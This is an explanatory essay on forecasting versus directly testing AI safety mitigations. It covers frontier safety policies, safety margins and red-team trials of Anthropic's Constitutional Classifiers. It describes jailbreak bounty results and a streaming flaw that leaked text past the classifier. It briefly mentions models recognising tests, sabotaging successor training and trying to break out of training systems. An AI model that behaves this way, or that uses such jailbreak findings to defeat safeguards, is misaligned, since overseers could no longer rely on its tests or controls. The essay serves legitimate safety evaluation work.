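# Forecasting how well AI safety mitigations will work, and when testing them directly is enough

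## What is a mitigation forecast, and how does it differ from a test?

A mitigation is any measure an AI developer takes, whether in training, deployment or security, to lower the risk that its most capable models cause serious harm. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. They can be dangerous if misused, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and a model that works with little supervision can also do damage nobody asked for. Once the mitigation and the model both exist, the developer can test how well the mitigation works on that model. A mitigation forecast is a prediction of the result based on other evidence, such as a smaller test, an earlier model or expert judgement.

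The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes most of the mitigations in common use in a report on its members' practices. Refusal training uses examples and feedback to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Input and output classifiers are separate programs, usually smaller than the model, that check what a user sends and what the model writes and block whatever looks dangerous. Monitoring uses software, and sometimes staff, to look through conversations for misuse that isn't apparent from any single message. Account measures include identity checks and account suspensions. Access limits restrict who can use the model or its riskier abilities, and a developer may begin with a small group of vetted customers. Weight security protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers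 or account checks, and the Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to train the refusals away.

All of these except weight security are safeguards in a narrower sense, because they stop or deter users from getting harmful help from a deployed model. Some are easier to test than others. A developer can run a classifier on thousands of prompts overnight, but no comparable test shows how many would-be attackers an identity check will deter.

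A direct test measures a finished mitigation on the model it will protect, under conditions as close to deployment as the developer can manage. It usually compares the model with and without its mitigations. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines the pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing, so that its answers show what it can do. The post-mitigation model is the version users get, with refusals and filters. The term "pre-mitigation" can mislead, because developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse in one process. They then have no earlier unprotected version and must build one for the comparison.

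A mitigation forecast is a stated expectation, ideally a number with a range, of how well a mitigation will work under conditions nobody has yet observed. It often relies on extrapolation, which means inferring a value outside the measured range. Developers and regulators ultimately want to know the residual risk. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *residual risk* in its computer security glossary as the portion of risk that remains once security measures are in place.

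### An invented example

Suppose a developer writes 100 requests for help with a serious crime and gives each one to a model once. The model complies with 90. The developer then adds two mitigations, refusal training and a classifier, and runs the same requests again. This time the model complies with 2, so compliance has fallen by about 98%.

This is a good result, but it is easy to read too much into it. The percentage depends on how often the unprotected model complied. If it had complied with only 10 requests, the same 2 failures would be an 80% reduction, even though the safeguard was the same. The sample is also small. With 2 failures in 100, a standard 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Real tests can be even smaller. Bowen and colleagues used 39 dangerous chemistry questions, and found that three leading models of the time complied with 10–15% of them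 and a fourth with about half.

With only one try per request, two quite different safeguards could also produce the same count. In one case, the same two requests get through every time and the other 98 never do. In the other, every request gets through about one time in fifty, and these two happened to succeed in this test. In the second case, a user who sends the same request fifty times has roughly a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, provided the tries are independent and the account stays open. Every compliant answer also counts the same, whether the model gave away the hardest step of the crime or something from a school textbook.

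More tries and better scoring would fix much of this. But even a very careful test would not answer questions about things outside the test.

### Four gaps between the test and the world

The most obvious gap is scale. If the true rate is 2% and real requests resemble those in the test, simple multiplication shows that a million harmful requests will produce about 20,000 harmful answers. Rare failures are harder to extrapolate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a kind of prompt that would probably be absent from a test of a million prompts but would appear about a hundred times in a deployment of ten billion. At that rate, one in a hundred million, the test has only about a 1% chance of including such a prompt. If the failure is severe enough, those hundred cases could matter more than all the ordinary ones.

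Researchers can sometimes forecast failures they haven't seen from the pattern of the worst ones they have seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that researchers have extrapolated harmful behaviour to up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. At that limit, a test of a million prompts could support a forecast for a billion, but not for ten billion. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* notes that the forecast may fail when deployment brings a rare kind of input that the test set lacked.

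Test conditions also differ from real use. The developer's staff wrote the 100 requests, but real attackers write their own, talk to each other and keep trying. The Frontier Model Forum warns that results may depend heavily on how closely a test matches real use, including attackers' financial incentives, their tools and the limits on how fast they can send requests. It also warns that safeguards can weaken as attackers find new ways around them. Using the 2% measured on release day to estimate the rate six months later is therefore a forecast, even if the model and classifier stay the same.

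Bowen and colleagues conclude that post-mitigation tests give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, since nobody can list every jailbreak (a trick of wording or context that gets past a model's refusals). Some developers make the test harsher by giving their red teams, the people or programs they use to try to make a safeguard fail, more access than they expect real attackers to have. This is sensible, but it still doesn't give an upper bound, because the red team can miss a jailbreak that an attacker later finds.

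The model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness would undermine even a large and varied set of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found much less of it when researchers used real users' prompts instead of conventional tests, and these simulated deployments were also more informative about misbehaviour after release. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but it's less clear that the method helps with determined attackers, who deliberately do things earlier users didn't.

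Test results also become a less reliable guide when the developer replaces the model. The new model may be able to interpret requests in code or an obscure language that the old one couldn't, and its refusals come from a new round of training. Some mitigations may carry over unchanged, but the Frontier Model Forum says that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, generally need retraining for each new version. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing refusals even on models too weak to be dangerous, arguing that the results show whether the same measures could block harmful requests to a stronger model. This is sound advice, but the results apply to the stronger model only to the extent that refusals survive the change, which must itself be forecast. Trends in training don't settle that question either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a model's overall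 prediction error follows regular laws as models grow, while individual abilities can appear abruptly and break the trend.

A forecast also requires estimating how much real-world harm a test score implies. The compliance rate measures how often the model answers, and most answers, even bad ones, injure nobody. The 98% reduction might remove nearly all the harm if the people who would have misused the model give up at the first refusal, or very little if most of the danger comes from a few skilled and patient people who get through. The test result is the same in both cases, so a developer needs information about attackers to judge which is more likely. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to combine data on safeguards with experts' estimates of how many adversaries there are, what resources they have and how long they would keep trying.

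### What a direct test settles

A direct test of the finished safeguard on the model that users will get closes the gap between models until the next update, because the developer doesn't have to infer from results on an older model. It can also narrow the gap in conditions by using realistic prompts and a capable red team, but only for attacks known at the time. A larger test narrows the gap in scale but doesn't close it, because deployment will nearly always be larger. Direct testing barely narrows the gap between scores and harm, because a developer can't release a weapon recipe to see what people do with it.

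A developer who has tested a safeguard thoroughly still relies on a projection when releasing it. They expect the results from thousands of prompts, tested over several weeks, to hold across billions of uses by strangers, though they may not write this down as a forecast.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the assessment missed something, and that someone circumvents or disables the mitigations. The chapter also distinguishes a test's internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate in its own setting, from its external validity, meaning that the result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere.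 Adding prompts to a test mostly improves its internal validity.

Repeated testing can replace some forecasting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuously having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of the closed systems in which it trains new ones. Each round replaces an old forecast with a new measurement. Some forecasting is still needed, because the next model trained in these systems may be stronger than any that has tried to break out.

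### Forecasting capability, mitigation and residual risk

Discussions of AI forecasting often fail to distinguish three kinds of prediction, each of which can be right or wrong independently of the others. A capability forecast concerns what a model will be able to do, or when. Under the EU chapter, signatories are explicitly asked to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at a meeting of the code's signatories considered combining different companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry.

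A mitigation forecast concerns how much of that ability will reach people who would misuse it, or how reliably some control will hold. A forecast of residual risk concerns the harm left over, which depends on both the ability and the mitigation. Suppose the invented model's successor has the same 2% compliance rate, but each harmful answer helps an attacker five times as much. A forecast that the safeguard would hold steady would be correct, but residual risk would still rise about fivefold if attackers tried as often as before. Errors in the two forecasts also multiply, so a developer who underestimates both the danger of each answer and the compliance rate by a factor of three underestimates the risk by a factor of nine.

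OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) calls for separate reports on a model's capabilities and on how well its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy. These details may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI's later account still has it evaluating models and safeguards at each stage.

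Residual risk also depends on things that neither report measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which the case for a release can take into account how widely the model will be available and what abilities and mitigations other public models have. Under its own framework, OpenAI also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the 98% reduction is still accurate but prevents much less harm, because attackers can use the rival's model instead.

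The EU chapter covers the mitigation forecast least explicitly of the three. Signatories have to give dates or ranges for future capabilities and estimate the probability and severity of harm. For mitigations, they describe the measures they have, the limitations of those measures, and what they plan to add over the next six months. The safety margin has to allow for these measures working less well than expected, but the chapter's provisions on mitigations don't require a numerical estimate of the shortfall.

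## Why forecast a mitigation instead of waiting to test it?

Developers need mitigation forecasts because they make some decisions before there is anything to test. A developer has to choose which safeguards to build and when to start, decide whether to go ahead with a training run, and tell regulators and the public what it plans to do. It could still test each safeguard on the finished model and hold back the release if the test went badly, but the results would come too late to inform those earlier decisions.

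These decisions need forecasts of very different quality. A developer may start work on a safeguard just because it will probably help, but would want a much better-founded estimate before relying on it to publish a model's weights, since nobody can take the weights back.

### A six-month safeguard with an uncertain deadline

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for a new set of safeguards that its teams were still building. The plans, which appear in a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP (Anthropic, 2026), describe four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring that examines suspicious material more closely, and procedures for finding and patching jailbreaks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, has stressed how much effort these protections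 took.

Suppose a safeguard like this takes six months to build. The developer expects its models to cross a risk threshold, the capability level at which it has said it will need the safeguard, between four and ten months from now. For simplicity, assume every date in that range is equally likely.

| Work begins | Safeguard ready | Chance the model crosses first | Average gap if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
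| Today | Month 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 month |
| In two months | Month 8 | 2 in 3 | 2 months |
| In four months | Month 10 | Certain | 3 months |
| When the model crosses | Six months after crossing | Certain | 6 months |

Even if work begins today, there is a one-in-three chance that the model will be ready before the mitigation. The developer would have had to start two months ago to rule out a gap. If nobody uses the model until the mitigation is ready, the gap only costs the developer some sales. The gap is dangerous if staff are already using the model widely without the protection the developer thought it would need.

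So far this is an argument for starting early, and it uses only a forecast of capability. The developer could begin today without predicting how well the safeguard will work. That prediction becomes useful once the developer allows for failure. Suppose the developer gives the finished safeguard a 70% chance of meeting its target the first time it is tested, and fixing it after a failure would take another three months. The safeguard will be ready before the threshold is crossed if it passes and the crossing comes after month six (0.7 × 4/6), or if it needs fixing and the crossing comes after month nine (0.3 × 1/6). The total probability is about 52%, down from 67% for a safeguard that was certain to pass.

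The developer could also build a second design alongside the first. If it has the same odds and fails for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one safeguard working in time rises to about 62%. But if the developer had been 95% confident in the first design, the second would have added only about two percentage points, and probably wouldn't have justified six months of a team's time. A fairly crude forecast is enough for this choice, because the developer only needs to know whether the first design is almost certain to work, not whether its failure rate will be 1% or 3%.

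Real deadlines are vaguer than this one, because a developer may not be able to tell when a model has crossed the line. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. When it launched the previous model, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In effect, Anthropic did some of the work early because it didn't trust itself to recognize when a model had reached the threshold.

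### Risk before release, and steps nobody can undo

Waiting for the release test makes most sense when the danger begins with release, as it mostly does with misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes a danger that can begin earlier, in which a model with wide access inside an AI company interferes with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. The policy identifies AI companies as the most likely place for this to happen in the near term. A test just before public release would come too late, because by then the model might have been working inside the company for months.

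The developer can run the test earlier, before internal use. This helps, but there is no finished model to test before or during training. Under the European Commission's code of practice, signatories run lighter evaluations during development, at trigger points they can choose to set by date, training stage or amount of computing power. Somebody still has to forecast whether a result at one checkpoint will hold until the next, though this short-term forecast is probably easier than one for a model that nobody has started to train. Security has to be ready as soon as the model is good enough to use, even before release, because its weights are worth stealing from then on.

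A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch a classifier, close an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI, points out that developers may have to update their mitigations as attackers' tools and methods improve. Developers can't update those copies, so the decision to publish depends on how well the original mitigations will resist all later attacks.

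The harm may also be irreversible. The SaferAI assessment argues that aviation and nuclear power became safer by learning from accidents, and that AI developers can't count on doing the same if one accident could be a catastrophe. That is a good reason to think ahead, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. A developer with a poor forecast of an irreversible step may do better to avoid the step than to improve the forecast. One alternative, which the European Commission's code lists among its example mitigations, is to give vetted users access first, widen access as evidence comes in, and not offer the weights for download at the start. Each stage is then a test for the next, and the developer can still return to an earlier one.

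### The case for waiting

The main argument for waiting is that the developer doesn't yet know what it will be protecting, or against whom. The next model may have abilities that nobody planned for, and evidence from today's model may not carry over to it. The thresholds a developer plans for can also change quickly. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Its new policy replaced this with one based on doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Even a fully accurate forecast, made in January, of how well mitigations would work at the old threshold would have been obsolete within weeks.

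Tests also go out of date. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, specified some evaluations in advance. The company dropped that approach in October 2024 because the most accurate tests available changed often, and fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted.

Mitigations also improve over time, so a developer that settles on a design today gives up whatever researchers learn in the next few months. If it has announced the design publicly, it may feel obliged to build it even if a better one appears. In the invented timeline, a two-month delay doubles the chance of being late. Delaying could still be the right choice if a much better design was about to become available, but the developer would need to estimate how much better.

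A test is also more accurate than a forecast, because it measures the actual safeguard on the actual model. It has the limits described in the previous section, but a forecast has most of those too, along with uncertainty about what the test will find. If the developer can hold back a release that fails the test, it's hard to see what an early forecast adds.

Relying on an overly optimistic forecast can do harm. Suppose a company trains a more dangerous model because it expects an effective classifier to be ready by the time training ends. If the classifier is late or works poorly, the company has a model it might not have trained if it had waited to test the classifier. An overly pessimistic forecast leads the company to waste money on safeguards it doesn't need, which is a much smaller mistake.

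These arguments are strong, but they rely on the developer holding back. Developers' written commitments give only moderate reassurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy to stop development if their safeguards fell short. None got more than 50%, and eight got 25% or less. Anthropic's old policy implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but version 3 removed that language. Williams and Freund were less worried by the change than some other critics, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

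Competition therefore weakens the case for waiting. A company that learns in the week of a planned launch that a safeguard has failed must choose between a costly delay and a risky release. If it had learned six months earlier that the safeguard would probably fail, it could have built another. But an early warning only helps if such warnings are right reasonably often, and advocates of forecasting have to show that this is possible, as well as that forecasts are needed. Waiting makes sense when the danger starts at release, the developer will accept a delay, and a test would catch a bad safeguard. If any of these conditions is missing, the developer has to rely on some kind of forecast, even if only an implicit one.

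### Buffers in place of precise forecasts

A developer that can't say exactly when it will need a mitigation can leave a safety buffer by acting while its models are still some distance short of the threshold. With the buffer in its first policy, Anthropic aimed to detect danger early enough that models could still grow sixfold before they reached it.

A buffer of this kind is measured in growth, so its length in months depends on how fast models are growing. In an illustration Anthropic gives in another context, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective growth is ninefold. If progress then runs at double speed, a year brings two years' worth of growth, or 81-fold. A sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months at the first rate, which is long enough for the invented six-month safeguard, but just under five months at the second, which is too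 short. Choosing the right size therefore requires a forecast of progress, which is part of what the buffer was meant to avoid.

Anthropic found the buffer hard to apply even when capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported that its evaluations in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin. Its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions", so it had used observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because of the smooth improvement, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The October 2024 policy replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect capabilities.

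The safety margin in the European Commission's code is more flexible, with no set size, but it has to suit the particular risk. When setting it, signatories can consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. Companies could sensibly do the same for mitigations. If a company's past safeguards let through three times as many harmful answers as it expected, it should plan for something similar next time. It can only make that correction if it wrote down what it expected.

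### What the policies ask for

Anthropic's policy now specifies mitigations less far in advance than it used to. According to Williams and Freund, the old version set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), groups of mitigations that became stricter as models became more capable. It covered two levels beyond the company's current models, although Anthropic never clearly defined the standards for the higher one. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, specifies mitigations only for the next level of capability.

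In version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic explains that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which mitigations will then be enough. It found that a fixed list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". The policy instead describes, for each threshold, the argument a developer should be able to make. If a model could help people with basic scientific training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can choose its own mitigations as long as the argument is sound.

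The policy still contains forecasts, but without numbers. For those same weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It also says it expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard, though it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For models that could automate AI research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. An outsider would struggle to show that either expectation had turned out wrong.

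Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals that it grades in public. One goal, which could be checked, is for its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to look for them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported meeting two goals that were easier to verify. It had launched some ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are useful, but they are less informative about risk because neither measures how much protection the company has gained.

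Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. If it has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that case and its own protections are weaker. The first commitment requires Anthropic to forecast competitors' progress as well as assess its own mitigations.

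OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company has since begun to rewrite, also has less detail about more dangerous models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the framework specifies security measures for models at the High capability level but not at Critical, the next level up. It lists possible safeguards and ways to test them without committing OpenAI to either, though it does commit the company to halt further development at the Critical level.

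A developer that wants to train such a model safely could first write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk will stay acceptable. The developer might argue that the model will be unable to do serious harm, that controls would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Before training, the first argument depends on a capability forecast and the second on a mitigation forecast. After training, tests can replace at least part of both forecasts, so a safety case that is never updated would leave out much of the best evidence.

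The EU code requires signatories to plan further ahead than Anthropic now does, at least on paper. For each risk they divide into tiers, they must define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Measure 1.1, the source of the date estimates mentioned earlier, also requires a high-level description of the mitigations they would need at each tier, but not an estimate of how much those mitigations would reduce the risk. A signatory could comply by writing that it will need stronger classifiers in about a year, without saying how strong it expects them to be.

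Other provisions of the European Commission's code assume that signatories have some idea of how risks and mitigations will change. Signatories have to act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. They must reassess their whole framework if mitigations are likely to become materially less effective. When they report on a finished model, they must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would fail. This last duty may be the most useful, because regulators learn what to watch for and companies don't have to give a probability they can't support.

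CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the Commission's AI Office and the code's signatories discussed how information on models' real-world use could complement the evaluations that developers run before release. Such information can correct a forecast if the harm it reveals is small enough to learn from.

### Something to hold a developer to

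Forecasting can also make companies more accountable. A company that promises only "adequate" safeguards can decide what that means after seeing the results. If it says in advance that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts will succeed, outsiders can object that 1% is too many and later check whether it met the target. Legal enforcement may also be possible, since California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

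*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* checked the twelve companies' published policies for this sort of commitment, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, each company should commit that if a model reaches a certain measured level of capability, its mitigations will reach a certain measured strength. The company should also explain in advance why that strength would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

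No company did this fully. Google DeepMind came closest, with 50%, because it gave some reasons for matching particular security levels to particular threats. OpenAI and Meta got 25% for referring to safety cases or similar approaches, but neither justified its thresholds in advance. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate, or proved that these safeguards would meet the standards it had described. The top score for such proof was 25%, which six companies received, mostly for promising to test their safeguards. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

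The low scores should be read with some caution. The assessment covers what companies have published, and a company may have done the analysis privately. The scoring involves judgement, and much of the material on Anthropic is quoted from the policy that version 3 replaced. "Proof" is also a high standard for a safeguard that has to withstand people trying to get around it. Still, none of the companies published a target with a reason for it, though they were free to do so.

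The companies were more precise about protecting weights from theft, where the best overall score was 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. The assessment suggests that security teams can draw on established practice, while teams working on safeguards have no equivalent. If so, some of the companies' vagueness reflects real ignorance, and requiring numbers might mostly lead them to invent some.

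Firm commitments can also give companies a reason to hide bad news. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly for this reason. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly mitigations or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Forecasts of mitigations could suffer in the same way, because a company that expects a fine or a scandal if it misses its target will choose an easy one. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

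Anthropic's older policy had a more modest requirement that avoids some of these problems. Before relying on its ASL-3 safeguards, the company had to specify what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted level of risk. It then had to review the system's performance at reasonable intervals. A developer could do this without predicting an exact failure rate. For example, it might state before launch that it expects outsiders to find no more than two serious jailbreaks in the first three months, and that it will restrict access if they find five.

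## What does testing a finished safeguard show?

Testing a finished safeguard shows how well it held up against certain attackers over a certain period. To judge what the result means for other attackers, a reader has to know what the developer wanted the safeguard to stop, who attacked it, and how much help they had.

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recommends that developers evaluate safeguards in five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence of how well they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The steps cover safeguards against misuse but not security against theft.

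### Stating the requirement and describing the safeguard

The requirement can come from the developer's own usage policy. If the policy forbids using the model for cyberattacks, the safeguards are required to prevent that use. The AI Security Institute also suggests that the developer state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

These details can decide whether a safeguard passes. A safeguard that lets through one dangerous answer a week fails if the developer wants to stop an expert who lacks a single piece of information, but it may be good enough against a novice who would need dozens of correct answers in a row.

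In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as a procedure for patching jailbreaks, keep the other safeguards working over time. A developer can easily leave maintenance out of a test, because there is nothing to patch yet on release day.

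A full list also helps testers decide what to attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testing safeguards one at a time makes it easier to locate a weakness, while testing them together can reveal faults in how they interact, even when each works properly on its own.

### The same model with and without its mitigations

Evidence for the third step can come from red-teaming, running the safeguards on existing sets of prompts, or automated attacks by other AI systems. The AI Security Institute recommends that outsiders gather some of this evidence or check what the developer has gathered.

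Whatever the testing method, a low rate of harmful answers could mean that the safeguard worked or that the model lacked dangerous knowledge to begin with. Bowen and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test each model before and after adding the safeguard and interpret the two results together.

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
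| **Little dangerous knowledge** | Probably safe to offer, perhaps even with public weights | Possibly safe now, but the developer needs better refusals before its next model |
| **Much dangerous knowledge** | Possibly safe on the company's own servers, if it protects the weights | Not ready for any release |

They tried to place four leading models of the time in this scheme. Companies keep unmitigated versions private, so the researchers estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that relate to weapons but are mild enough that the released models almost never refused them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o was the model that complied about half the time on the 39 dangerous questions described earlier.

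The two OpenAI models therefore had similar knowledge but needed different remedies, a difference that a test of knowledge alone would have missed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025), a summary of the study, concludes that o1 looked suitable for controlled access if OpenAI kept the model's weights secure, while GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards.

The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an assessment of the models. The researchers acknowledge that their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. If they had set the one for knowledge at 80%, all four models would have counted as safe on that measure. The test had 39 questions, so the other three models' compliance rates of 10–15% represent only four to six answers each. The researchers also asked the questions directly, so the study provides little evidence about jailbreaks,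 which they recommend testing separately.

The closest thing to a true before-and-after comparison used Meta's Llama-3 models, whose weights are public. Bowen and colleagues retrained these models to help with any request. The retrained models refused far less but did about as well on the multiple-choice questions, which suggests that such questions are a reasonable way to estimate what an unmitigated model knows.

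Developers can make this comparison properly because they have both versions. The researchers reviewed companies' published reports and found that OpenAI had given detailed results for both versions of o1. Anthropic had reported only on versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google only on the mitigated Gemini 1.5.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has since published unusually detailed results for one defence, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may give recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations, and the team trains an input classifier and an output classifier on them. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off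 partway through.

The safeguard had to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. The researchers chose this requirement with novices in mind, because someone without training who wanted to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong.

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The team estimated from usage logs and surveys that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a 90% interval from roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions,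 and nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

This was a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company couldn't have used it. The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and tested it automatically on jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

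The thousands of hours and the 0.38 points apply to different versions of the system. People spent those hours attacking the version that refused nearly half of all traffic. The 0.38 figure is for the usable version, which had faced only automated attacks.

The 86% should also be read with care, because the team discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model. On a sample of the prompts people had written, the success rate was about 14% with ordinary refusal training alone and 0.5% with both of the prototype's classifiers added. The failure rates of the two protected systems, 4.4% and 0.5%, differ almost ninefold. Yet the classifiers removed about 95% of successful attacks in both cases. If that pattern held more widely, the proportional reduction would be a better basis for a forecast than the failure rate, but two tests with different prompts, classifiers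 and scoring rules are weak evidence that it does.

Several findings from the human test would have been hard to predict. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team discovered that the surrounding software had kept sending text for up to 128 tokens (short pieces of words) after the classifier flagged it. The system had failed even though the classifier worked, which is the kind of fault the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing for. The questions also varied a lot in difficulty. Four reports included a successful attack on the hardest question and more than thirty included one on the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have made the defence look better or worse. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited the scoring rules instead of beating the classifiers. Some answers that counted as successes were probably not much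 use to an attacker.

On his weblog, Simon Willison criticised the choice of a universal jailbreak as the target, because he thought one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. That's a fair objection if the attacker is an expert who needs only one or two answers, since the jailbreaks in the nine reports that got more than six answers might have given such a person everything they wanted. It has less force against Anthropic's requirement, which was about novices. Assessing both kinds of attacker requires knowing how many answers each jailbreak obtained, as well as whether any was universal.

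### The public trial and the 2026 successors

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and considered another borderline.

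The earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak hadn't ruled this out. If people found one every 1,000 hours on average, at random, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. Finding none in that time therefore gives reasonable confidence only that the true rate is lower than one per 1,000 hours, and a rate of one per 3,700 hours is consistent with that result. The calculation is rough, since attackers don't search at random and the public may have faced a different version of the classifiers, but it shows that even thousands of hours of testing can establish little about a rare event.

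Anthropic argues that the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader quickly told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and patched weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but real attackers have longer than a week.

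The next generation of the defence took much less compute to run. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first retested a version of the old design, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. They then replaced these with an "exchange" classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt. They next built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a probe that reads the model's internal activity does the first check with almost no extra compute.

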